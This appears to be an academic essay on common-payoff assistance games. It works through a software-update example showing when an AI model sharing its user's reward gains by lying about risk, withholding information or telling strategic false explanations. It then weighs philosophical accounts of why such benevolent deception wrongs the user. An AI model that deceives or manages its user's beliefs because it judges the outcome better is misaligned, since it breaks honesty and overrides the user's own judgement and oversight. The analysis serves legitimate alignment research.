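# What common-payoff models omit about a human's interest in not being deceived

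## Teams that share one reward

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so no outcome is better for one player and worse for another. AI safety researchers use such games to model a team made up of a person and an AI system that acts on her behalf. Both receive the person's reward, and the best team is the one that earns the most of it.

A shared reward is appealing because it prevents an assistant from doing well while its user does badly, as could happen if the assistant had its own aims. But a user who is about to make a mistake may end up better off, by her own standards, if the assistant misleads her. She may still feel that she has lost something, and it is unclear whether a model built on one shared reward can account for that loss.

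In the example used throughout, an engineer must approve or stop a software update. She has no time to read the code, so she decides based on a report from her AI assistant, which has tested the update and reports the risk as either low or high. She wants a system that works and dislikes needless delay. The assistant's score depends on exactly those two things, weighted as she weighs them.

### What the model contains

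A *state* is a full description of the world. An *action* is something a player does. An *observation* is what a player sees, which may be much less than the state. A *policy* is a rule that determines what a player does after each history of observations and actions, and a *reward* is a number that scores what happens.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, put these parts together as follows, with H for the human and A for the assistant:

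$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^A\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, \{\Omega^H, \Omega^A\}, O, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the update example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states $s$ of the world | the update is sound or faulty, installed or not |
| $A^H, A^A$ | the actions open to each player | she approves or stops; the assistant reports low or high risk |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how likely an outage is once she approves a faulty update |
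| $\Theta$ | the possible reward parameters $\theta$ (theta), which only the human observes | how much she minds an outage compared with a delay |
| $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ | the shared reward | the worth of the result to her |
| $\Omega^H, \Omega^A$ | the observations each player can receive | the report on her screen; the assistant's test log |
| $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$ | the probability of each pair of observations | how reliably a fault shows up in the log |
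| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$ | how common faulty updates are, and how engineers' priorities vary |
| $\gamma$ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much later rewards count against present ones |

The row for theta makes this an *assistance* game. Only the human knows the reward parameters, and the assistant must infer them from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise the model, said on the podcast AXRP that theta might represent something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, or something closer to how she feels from day to day. He granted that each reading strains an assumption. People don't plainly observe their own welfare functions at the outset, and their moods change.

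The human's policy $\pi^H$ takes in the whole history of her own observations and actions and returns a probability for each thing she might do next. The assistant's policy $\pi^A$ works in the same way on the assistant's own history. If one player's policy is fixed, a *best response* is a policy for the other player that earns the most expected reward alongside it. A pair of policies is *optimal* when no other pair earns more of

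$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right],$$

which is the reward the team can expect over the whole game, with later rewards discounted.

The reward $R$ depends on the state, the human's action, the assistant's action, and theta, but not on the human's observations or beliefs. Suppose the engineer approves the same sound update on two occasions, with the same report on her screen. The first time, she believes the report. The second time, she thinks it is worthless and approves the update because it is late on a Friday. $R$ has the same value both times. Since the report is itself an action, a modeller could add a penalty for reporting low risk when the risk is high. But the engineer's resulting beliefs would still not affect the reward unless the modeller also included them in the state.

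In practice, modellers tend to reward completing the task. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. The team gained a point for each correct block placed or broken and lost a point for each incorrect one. This reward is sensible for a building game, and the assistant reduced the number of actions that real players needed. The reward has no term for what the player believes about the assistant or the house, but it hardly needs one for this purpose.

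### Why sharing a reward seemed to rule out deception

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model's best-known predecessor. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behavior. The cooperative version makes her a player who knows that the robot is watching, and gives the robot the same reward she receives. The paper contrasts this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for employees who have their own desires, whereas a robot need not have any. On this view, the trouble between people and AI systems comes entirely from the robot's ignorance of what the human wants.

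When teammates have no conflict of interest, they should communicate frankly without being asked. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. She first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she took the best reward on her own turn, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. She accepts the small loss to inform the robot because they share the reward.

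*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to control. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which is worth $U_a$ to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows $U_a$. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the action being worth 6 and −2. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3 on average, because a rational human allows the action when it is worth 6 and switches the robot off when it is worth −2. The paper proves that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

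The result depends on the human being competent. If the robot is sure of what she wants and expects her to choose badly, it has no reason to defer to her. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive that can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training an AI system on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can be fooled, so that method can reward a system for fooling them. In an assistance game, the score depends on the true reward and not on anybody's approval. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, is more guarded. It says that the assistance-game framing helps "to some degree" with avoiding deception, and that a system can still malfunction if the designer gets the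 game's parameters wrong.

A shared reward removes the assistant's motive to deceive the human at her expense. Because the assistant gains only when she gains, it has no use for a false report that leaves her worse off. This protection matters, but it doesn't extend to false reports that leave her better off.

The early models could hardly have revealed this omission. In the 2016 cooperative game, both players see the full state of the world and only theta is hidden, so the robot has no private facts about the world to misreport. In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth, and the robot's announcement is true by construction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count deception among the complications that their simple game represents, but the robot cannot deceive the human within the game.

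In these models, only the human could mislead, and only about her own preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that the honest message is her best one, but they note an exception that arises when she errs. If she foresees that a passing error will make her pick the option that is worth less to her, her best message may be one that leads the robot to misjudge her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues do not expect this to remain her best strategy over repeated play.

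Recent work often keeps the older arrangement. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, has a human who knows the objective and a robot that must learn it by watching her act in a shared environment. Emmons and colleagues instead gave each player separate observations, so the assistant could know things about the world that the human does not. They could then ask whether an assistant that fully shares her goals might still obstruct her view for her own benefit.

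### Lies, half-truths and silence

The most familiar way to mislead an engineer is to lie to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that she believe it. An assistant lies in this sense if its tests found a serious fault but it tells the engineer that the risk is low so that she will believe it.

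*Deception* means intentionally causing or sustaining a belief in someone that the deceiver takes to be false. Unlike lying, it has to succeed, since a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but deceives no one. It also doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, or misleading by a true statement. The assistant could mislead in the same way by saying "the last forty updates of this kind caused no trouble".

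Withholding information is harder to classify. If the engineer wrongly believes that the update is safe, and the assistant keeps quiet so that she will go on believing it, the assistant is deceiving her. If the silence leaves her unsure, she has less information but no false belief. Some philosophers count this as deception too, and call it negative deception. It is more useful here to separate the two cases, as Emmons and colleagues do. They define *observation interference* as an action that gives the human less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward.

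Papers on common-payoff models avoid the word "deception" for a good reason. A human who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities she assigns match how often things turn out true. If an engineer knows that her assistant reports low risk for every update, whatever the tests show, she learns nothing from the report and falls back on the general rate of faulty updates. She is less certain than she might have been, but she would be deceived only if she were mistaken about how the assistant reports.

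The survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets aside whether software can intend anything and defines deception by its function: an AI system deceives when its signals lead someone to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. This definition fits poorly with a shared reward, because the assistant has no benefit apart from the human's. It also seems to count honest errors that happen to benefit the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) refers instead to the deceiver's intention *or goal*, and a game can supply a goal. For present purposes, a policy has enough intention if it selects the false report because of the belief it will produce in the engineer and because of what she will then do, whatever one thinks about the inner life of machines.

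### Deception for the user's good

Software designers have for decades misled people in ways that help them. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) named the practice for their field and defined it as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". The phrase seems to be older. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, a magazine report on their work, traces it to medicine, where some doctors leave out details of a diagnosis that they think would harm the patient.

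Adar's interest began with the electronic telephone switches of the 1960s, which occasionally misdialled. The engineers chose to put the call through to the wrong number anyway, and most callers assumed they had made the mistake themselves, hung up and dialled again. The University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017) describes a more recent case, in which the tax program TurboTax shows an animated progress bar of preset length so that customers will trust the calculation. Pacific Standard mentions experimental rehabilitation robots that under-report the force patients exert, so that they push past what they believe is their limit and recover sooner.

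These cases are not equally benevolent. The telephone company protected its reputation and let its customers take the blame. TurboTax may soothe its users, but it also sells them a product. The robot's deception is the most clearly benevolent, because the patient wants to recover and the false reading helps with that. A common-payoff model has no developer with a separate interest, so it contains only cases like the robot's. *Benevolent deception* will therefore mean deception that aims to benefit the person deceived and also raises the shared reward.

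We assume that the game lasts one round, with one report, one decision and one outcome, and that the engineer never learns she was deceived. If she found out in a longer game, she might ignore later reports that were true, and the team would earn less. A shared-reward model can include that loss, but it comes from lost trust and would obscure whether the deception itself harms her.

So take the engineer's policy $\pi^H$ as it is, errors included. Let $\pi^A_{\text{true}}$ be an assistant's policy that reports what the tests found, and $\pi^A_{\text{false}}$ one that sometimes gives her a false belief about the risk. Suppose that

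$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A_{\text{false}}) > J(\pi^H, \pi^A_{\text{true}}),$$

where the reward is the one she herself cares about, with her own theta. Has she lost anything? And if she has, can anyone write the loss down in the terms of the model?

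## How a shared reward comes to favour a false report

A false report can lead to a higher shared reward than a true one only if the human is making some kind of mistake. An assistant gains nothing by misleading a person who makes the best use of whatever it tells her. If she sometimes makes random errors, it may gain by telling her less. If she trusts its reports but follows a bad rule for acting on them, it may gain by lying.

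### A human who makes no mistakes

Someone deciding alone can never expect to do worse with more information, provided she uses it well, because she can always ignore it. Decision theorists say the value of information is never negative. Emmons and colleagues asked whether this still holds when a second player controls what she sees.

In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The machine keeps no log by default, but the assistant can turn logging on first, which lets the human see whether the installation worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Not running it earns 0. Without a log, the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and the team earns nothing. With a log, she runs it only after a success, so the team earns 0.5 on average.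 The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though half the time it will show a failure.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version for any assistant that knows nothing the human doesn't, showing that at least one optimal pair of policies contains no observation interference. The proof uses a definition from statistics, by which one signal is less informative than another if a person could produce it from the other without knowing the true state, for example by deleting some of the figures. If the assistant hides something in an optimal pair, it could show the human everything instead, and she could produce the less informative signal herself and act as she did before. The team gets the same reward, so the pair in which the assistant hides nothing is also optimal.

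An assistant with private knowledge may have to hide things. Suppose the human asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. The list shows her which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. It can't send her a message; it can only remove versions from the list. Installing a version that is both available and compatible earns 1, and anything else earns 0. The assistant does best by removing the incompatible versions and letting her pick any that remain.

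Removing a version counts as interference, since the human would learn more about what is available from the full list. Yet if she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, something she couldn't learn from the full one. So Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes in this sense if another policy, with the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward, would give more information to a human who knows the assistant's policy. The CUDA filter does not interfere in this sense, and they prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies that avoids such interference. This extends the value-of-information result from a single person to a team. They also prove that an assistant with a free and unlimited channel to the human need not remove anything from her list, but they point out that in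 practice messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

These theorems show that at least one optimal pair involves no interference, but other pairs may earn just as much and keep her uninformed. The shared reward gives the assistant no reason to hide things from such a person, but it doesn't always give it a reason to be open with her.

A false figure needn't mislead a human who knows the assistant's policy. If the assistant writes "5%" exactly when its tests show 10%, she reads "5%" as 10%. She can make a similar correction if she is unsure which policy it follows, as long as her probabilities for the possible policies are calibrated.

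However, the optimal human in these theorems may not behave like a real person. In another of the paper's examples, she chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about which company made the processor. The assistant knows neither preference and will later choose a computer for her. Choosing correctly then is worth 10, while today's choice is worth at most 1. Both of today's computers use ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only the minor preference. In theory, she could pick the first computer as a code for "I like graphics chips", but she and the assistant would first have to agree on the code. A real person would probably take the computer she prefers.

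With such a person, the assistant does best to make one of the computers look as if it had graphics chips and see which she picks. If she believes the display, the assistant has deceived her and the team is better off. This motive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she likes, though she would soon tire of answering a question before every decision.

### A human who errs at random

A common model of human error, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes mistakes likelier when they cost less. After a history $h$, the human chooses each action $a$ with a probability that grows with the reward she expects from it:

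$$\pi^H(a \mid h) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid a, h]\big)$$

The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing correctly.

Emmons and colleagues apply this to a human who must run a command with one of two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. One flag is worth 0. The other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which tells her which flag is better but not by how much. Set $\beta$ to 1. With the manual, she chooses between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half, so the team can expect

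$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 7\cdot\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1\cdot\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 3.86.$$

With the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average as far as she knows, so she always chooses between 4 and 0, and the team can expect

$$4\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.93.$$

A perfect chooser would earn 4 with either the manual or the summary. This human picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when she reads in the manual that little is at stake. The summary leaves that out, and with it she picks the wrong flag less than 2% of the time.

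The assistant withholds information here, but it doesn't deceive her. The summary is true, and her estimate of 4 is the right one for someone who has read only the summary. She lacks only a number that would sometimes have made her careless.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length or difficulty, so a one-line manual with the exact values would do the same harm. The whole effect comes from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, which is plausible in many settings but not always true.

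The motive to withhold also varies with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, when she does only a little better than chance, the manual yields about 2.60 and the summary about 2.39. A nearly random chooser favours the better flag only slightly, and it helps if she favours it more strongly when the stakes are high. So in this example the assistant withholds information from a fairly good chooser but not from a poor one. If $\beta$ is very high, the summary still does better, but only slightly.

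The pattern changes when the assistant also has private knowledge. Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which the human picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. She sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of two of them. The assistant can hide products from her. If she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. As she becomes more reliable, hiding so many wastes what she knows, and the assistant does better to hide fewer.

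When the human makes random errors, an outright lie could also raise the team's reward. Suppose the assistant told the human in the flag example that the better flag was worth 100. If she believed it, she would almost never pick the wrong one, and the team would earn very nearly 4, more than it earns with the manual or the summary. This can't happen in Emmons and colleagues' model, because their human responds to the assistant's actual policy and would discount the exaggeration.

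There is some evidence that exaggeration works on real people. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from. Participants answered by moving a slider that also recorded their confidence. They then saw an AI's advice on the same scale and could revise their answer, which they did only about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of when people revised their answers and by how much, then ran a computer search for the display of the AI's confidence that would most improve the final answers. The display could change how sure the AI seemed, but not which answer it favored. The display the search found made the AI look more confident than it was.

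When the researchers tested this display with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with the unaltered advice. Most of the gain came from the paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI can mislead its user, and they don't recommend the method for practical use.

Several features of the experiment favoured exaggeration. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers and was generally more accurate than any one person, so it isn't surprising that trusting it more helped. Participants also never learned which of their answers were right, so they had no chance to notice that the advice was overconfident.

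Honest advice might achieve some of the same gain. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reviews several studies in which calibrated confidence scores helped people no more than uncalibrated ones. It cites a theoretical explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, who point out that the human often knows things the AI does not. They argue that the AI's confidence should be accurate both overall and within each group of cases about which the human feels equally sure. If they are right, some of what looks like human error is a fault in the advice.

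### A human with a mistaken rule

Now return to the engineer, and suppose that she never errs at random. A successful update saves her 10 hours of work, a failed one costs her 40, and stopping an update earns 0. If the probability of failure is $p$, running the update is worth

$$10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p$$

hours on average, which is positive whenever the risk is below 20%. The engineer has never done this sum. Out of habit, she stops any update with a reported risk above 5%, though she would accept anything below 20% if she worked it out. The assistant's tests put the risk of the present update at 10%, and they are accurate.

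If the assistant reports "10%", she stops the update and the team earns 0. If it reports "5%", she believes it and runs the update, and the team can expect 5 hours. She is better off by her own standards, but the assistant has deliberately given her a false belief. This is benevolent deception, and an assistant that maximises the shared reward will choose it over reporting the true figure alone.

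How far does this generalise? Let $\pi^A_{\text{true}}$ be a policy of reporting everything the assistant knows, and suppose that reports affect the world only through what she does. If her policy $\pi^H$ is a best response to honest reporting, then

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A_{\text{true}}) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi^A_{\text{true}}) \ge \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi^A_{\text{false}}) \ge J(\pi^H, \pi^A_{\text{false}}).$$

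The equality follows from the definition of a best response. The middle step uses the value-of-information argument again, because a human given the truth could work out what the false report would have been and act on that instead. So deception never does better than honesty when the human best-responds to whatever policy the assistant actually follows. It can do better only if she would make poor use of honest reports.

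The engineer's rule, "run at 5% or below", makes poor use of accurate reports, but it is exactly right for an assistant that writes "5%" for every risk between 5% and 20% and tells the truth otherwise. No other pair of policies earns more. She makes every choice that a fully informed and careful engineer would make, but she is wrong about the risk in every case where the lie changes her choice.

Her mistaken rule gives the assistant a motive to manage what she knows, but she can be deceived only if she also misplaces her trust. Suppose she knows how the assistant reports but keeps her 5% rule. Three-quarters of updates have a 2% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. With honest figures, she runs only the safer ones, and the team averages 6.75 hours per update. If the assistant marks them all "routine", she correctly puts the average risk at 4%, runs every one, and the team averages 8 hours.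 The vague label raises the team's average without giving her a false belief. If half the updates carried the higher risk, the label would fail, because she would put the average at 6% and stop them all. The assistant could then get them all through only with a false figure that she believed.

A false figure can also produce a true belief. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that alters what a person sees to give her a more accurate picture of the world. It learns how she tends to misjudge things, then picks the display that should bring her beliefs closest to its own. In a video game about landing a spacecraft, the assistant learned to exaggerate the craft's tilt, and players landed better, possibly because people tend to underestimate tilt. Similarly, if the engineer habitually doubled every risk she read, a report of "5%" would leave her with the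 true figure of 10%.

Reddy and colleagues designed their assistant to make the user's beliefs accurate, whatever the task, and left the choice of action to the user. An assistant in a common-payoff game aims for the best action. The two aims agree as long as the person's only difficulty is perceiving the world. The engineer perceives the report correctly but applies a bad rule to it, so the report that would give her an accurate belief is different from the one that would lead her to choose well.

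### A lie as a short explanation

The assistant might instead report "10%" and show her the calculation. If she understands it, she runs the update and the team gains 5 hours, the same as from the lie, so the shared reward favours neither report. But if reading and checking the calculation takes her a quarter of an hour, and the reward counts that time, the team gains only 4.75 hours from the explanation, compared with 5 from the lie.

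This problem arises in AI planning, the study of how machines find sequences of actions that reach a goal. A robot's plan may look foolish to a person whose picture of the situation differs from the robot's. *Model reconciliation* explains the plan by correcting her picture until she can see that the plan is the best available. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) required every correction to be true according to the robot's own model, and noted that without this requirement the robot could give explanations it knows to be false.

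*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, drops the requirement that a robot's explanations be true. In its example, a robot is searching a damaged building, and its supervisor, who has only the original blueprint, asks for a photograph of the swimming pool. The robot plans a long route because rubble blocks other routes. To justify this route truthfully, it has to tell her about rubble in two places. It could instead say falsely that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either statement would convince her, and would change her picture of the building in only one place. A robot that aims for the shortest explanation that satisfies her will therefore choose a false one.

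Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe two uses for such lies in a team. A lie can replace an explanation that would take too long to give or follow, or it can steer a teammate toward whatever the robot expects to work best, which they call belief shaping. The false "5%" does both. They also observe that a lie may be harder for a robot to compute than a true explanation, because there are far more false models to search than true corrections.

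In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) stress that these lies can arise when the team's goals are precisely defined, so they don't depend on giving the robot the wrong goal. They think a designer has to program such behavior deliberately. That is true of model reconciliation, where someone must remove the requirement to be truthful. A common-payoff game has no such requirement unless the modeller adds one. The false report is one of the assistant's available actions, and a good enough search for the highest reward will find it.

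A false report may still fail to help. Sreedharan and colleagues ask how anyone could guarantee that a lie will raise the team's reward, since the robot may have a faulty sensor or may have overlooked something. If the assistant's tests were wrong and the real risk was 30%, running the update would lose 5 hours on average, and the engineer's excessive caution would have saved her from that loss. This is a serious objection to building such an assistant, but when the tests are accurate, the lie is still a pure gain in the model.

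To see what the model leaves out, ignore the time an explanation takes and compare three ways the update could go, all with a true risk of 10%:

| Report | The engineer's rule | Risk she believes | Decision | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | stop above 5% | 10% | stop | 0 |
| "5%" | stop above 5% | 5% | run | 5 |
| "10%" | run below 20% | 10% | run | 5 |

The payoff depends only on the state of the world and on whether the update runs, so the last two rows have the same payoff. Yet in the last row the engineer knowingly accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 hours, while in the row above she thinks the chance is one in twenty. Unless theta can encode a preference about this difference, the model treats her as equally well off in both cases.

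## Autonomy: why a helpful lie can still wrong someone

The deceived engineer gets as good an outcome as one who is told the true figure and decides correctly. People who think the lie still wrongs her usually say that it interferes with her *autonomy*, roughly her ability to run her life by her own judgement. But they disagree about how it interferes, and about which lies are wrong.

Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* calls a lie altruistic if it is meant to benefit someone else. To be paternalistic, it must be meant to benefit the person who hears it. Lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is altruistic but not paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which interferes with the means a person chooses, from *strong* paternalism, which interferes with her ends. The false "5%" is weak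 paternalism because it serves the engineer's own goals and bypasses only her 5% threshold. If even this lie wrongs her, lies that override her goals surely do too.

### A choice she never faced

Many people think lying is wrong because it manipulates. Stokke quotes Bernard Williams, who observes that we now find it natural to see deceiving people as a way of using them. Stokke also quotes Sissela Bok, who says that people who discover they were lied to about something important see that the lie left them unable to choose for themselves "according to the most adequate information available".

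On this account, the engineer has lost a choice, because she never got to decide whether to take the risk she was really running.

Bok adds that deceived people cannot act as they would have wanted to if they had known. This fits the engineer less well. She would have stopped the update if she had known only the true risk, but she would have run it, as she did, if she had also known that any risk below 20% is worth taking. The lie led her to the action she would have chosen with full information, so her complaint has to be that someone else made the choice.

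Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that bad information always makes a choice less autonomous. If someone picks a medicine based on inaccurate information and it fails to cure him, his choice may still have been autonomous. Likewise, a faulty sensor could give the engineer a wrong figure without anyone taking a decision away from her. But the assistant selects its false figure because of what she will do when she reads it. Dworkin's placebo example is closer to her case. A doctor misleads a patient about an inert pill, and the patient benefits from taking it. Dworkin still thinks the deception removes something important for autonomy, because it distorts the patient's reasoning.

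### An end she cannot share

Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) gives a stricter account, based on Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. An action violates this principle if the other person *cannot* agree to it or share its end, whether or not she would have minded. Suppose you steal something from a friend who was about to give it to you. She wanted you to have it too, but you have still used her, because she had no chance to agree.

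To agree to something, a person must know what is going on and have some power to stop it. A lie works only if she doesn't know about it. If the engineer knew the "5%" was false and approved the update anyway, she would be knowingly accepting a 10% risk, and the assistant would no longer be deceiving her.

For Korsgaard, people share the end of an action only if each of them can choose whether to contribute to it. This directly challenges the idea that a shared reward puts two players on the same side. The engineer and her assistant want the same result, as do the thief and the friend. But the engineer couldn't choose whether to contribute to running an update with a 10% risk, and equal payoffs don't give her that choice.

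Korsgaard also says that a deceiver treats another person's reason like a machine, looking for the right levers to pull. An assistant that computes a best response to the engineer's policy does something very similar. The engineer's bad rule does not excuse this. Korsgaard writes that in the Kingdom of Ends, Kant's ideal community, "poor judgment does not disqualify anyone for citizenship". The assistant may argue with the engineer about her rule, but it may not trick her.

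The same test applies to reports that contain no falsehood. Korsgaard objects even to withholding something, or stressing one point over another, to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. The engineer can agree to the assistant marking every update "routine" if she knows that it does this and can insist on the figures. She can't agree to it if the assistant adopts the label secretly so that she won't apply her rule, even if she happens to guess the average risk correctly.

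Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door asking where his intended victim is. Korsgaard disagrees, partly because such a murderer is probably already deceiving the person who answers, and argues that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil. An engineer with a bad habit is neither deceiving anyone nor doing evil, so her exception doesn't cover the assistant's lie.

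### Replacing her judgement

Seana Shiffrin offered another explanation of paternalism in 2000, and *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) develops it. On this view, a paternalist substitutes their own judgement for another person's, believing it is better. Shiffrin called this an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency. The assistant does this when it works out that the engineer's threshold is too low and, without telling her, chooses a report that puts its own threshold into effect. Its calculation ranks her rule below a better one, even if software may not be able to have a low opinion of anyone.

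This complaint applies even when nobody says anything false, since Cholbi also counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism. When the assistant showed its user a short summary because the full manual would have made her careless, it didn't deceive her, but it still managed her judgement for her. Showing the engineer the calculation would not be paternalistic, because she could examine it and decide for herself.

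Cholbi considers paternalism a strong but not decisive objection to an action. He also thinks that interfering with someone's means is generally less serious than interfering with her ends, which makes the engineer's complaint fairly mild.

### Lying as an abuse of testimony

Shiffrin later argued that lying is wrong for a reason that does not depend on manipulation, since some lies manipulate nobody. In Stokke's example, Alan asks his boss, Burt, for a cigarette break. Burt thinks Alan would be better off not smoking and says there is no time, though both know there is plenty. Burt has lied for Alan's good and closed off an option without deceiving him.

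In her 2014 book *Speech Matters*, Shiffrin argued that liars misuse the channels through which people tell one another what they think. *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (Shiffrin 2019) defends the argument against critics. People need rational grounds to trust that others say what they believe, because moral relationships and the peaceful settlement of conflicts depend on that trust. A liar acts on a motive that would destroy those grounds if everyone knew of it. Kate Greasley objected that this is at best an argument for lying convincingly. Shiffrin replied that her argument doesn't depend on the chances of discovery, and that concealing a lie well doesn't make it any less wrong. Her argument therefore applies even if the engineer never finds out.

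If the engineer knew that the assistant reports whatever figure leads her to the best decision, she could still trust its advice, because it shares her reward. She could read "5%" as "run it". But she could no longer trust the figure to tell her what the assistant's tests found.

This account rules out some lies that the manipulation account might allow. When the assistant writes "5%" for an engineer who doubles every risk she reads, it gives her an accurate belief but still asserts something it believes is false. The account doesn't cover true statements that mislead, since Shiffrin treats deception without lying as a separate, harder problem. An assistant that follows only a rule against lying could therefore switch to misleading people with true statements.

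Simpson, reviewing *Speech Matters*, questions whether lies do such fundamental damage. Most people live in real community with others who sometimes lie, and if we can rebuild relations with people who have been violent, we can surely rebuild them with people who have been deceitful. Simpson suggests that we may have only ordinary reasons against lying, which an emergency can override. This seems right about a single lie over a software update. Shiffrin's account is better at explaining why a practice of such lies would be bad than at explaining what this engineer has lost.

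### Lies that change no decision

Doctors have sometimes lied to patients about a fatal illness to keep them from becoming depressed. Police officers may tell a widow that her husband died instantly when he died in pain. These are standard examples of paternalistic lies, but they needn't change any decision. Stokke suggests that they may interfere with autonomy in the broader sense of governing one's own life. The widow has less control of her life because the lie distorts her picture of it.

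Similarly, in the update example, suppose the tests show a 4% risk and the assistant reports 1% so that the engineer will worry less over the weekend. She would have run the update either way. If a lie were wrong only when it took away a choice, this one would not be wrong. A reward that counts only working hours is the same for both reports, and one that also counted her peace of mind would be higher for the lie.

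One wrong figure barely affects her control of her life. The broader account is more persuasive if the assistant adjusts all her reports, because she would then be responsible for a system whose risks she didn't know, and would depend on the assistant as she might on a kind master.

### The case that she has lost nothing

According to *hedonism*, a person's life goes well to the extent that she enjoys it and does not suffer. On this view, a lie she never discovers can harm her only through its effects on her experience, and the false "5%" only improves her experience. With the truth, she would have lost five hours to a habit she never thought through. It is hard to see why that habit deserves deference when the goals it frustrates are also hers.

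A hedonist needn't be a consequentialist, but the two views fit together easily. An *act consequentialist* holds that an action is wrong only if some available alternative would have a better outcome. Consequentialists usually defend honesty by pointing to the indirect harms of lying. Stokke cites Mill, who thought that lying makes the liar less honest and undermines trust, and R. M. Hare, who warned that people underestimate how much their lies harm others. These are good reasons for real people to be wary of helpful lies, but they don't apply to a single round in which the deception works and nobody finds out.

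Arneson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Paternalism*, distinguishes the argument that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the argument that it violates a right whatever its consequences. Only the second argument applies here, and a hedonist will ask why anyone should have a right against something that makes their life better in every way they can notice.

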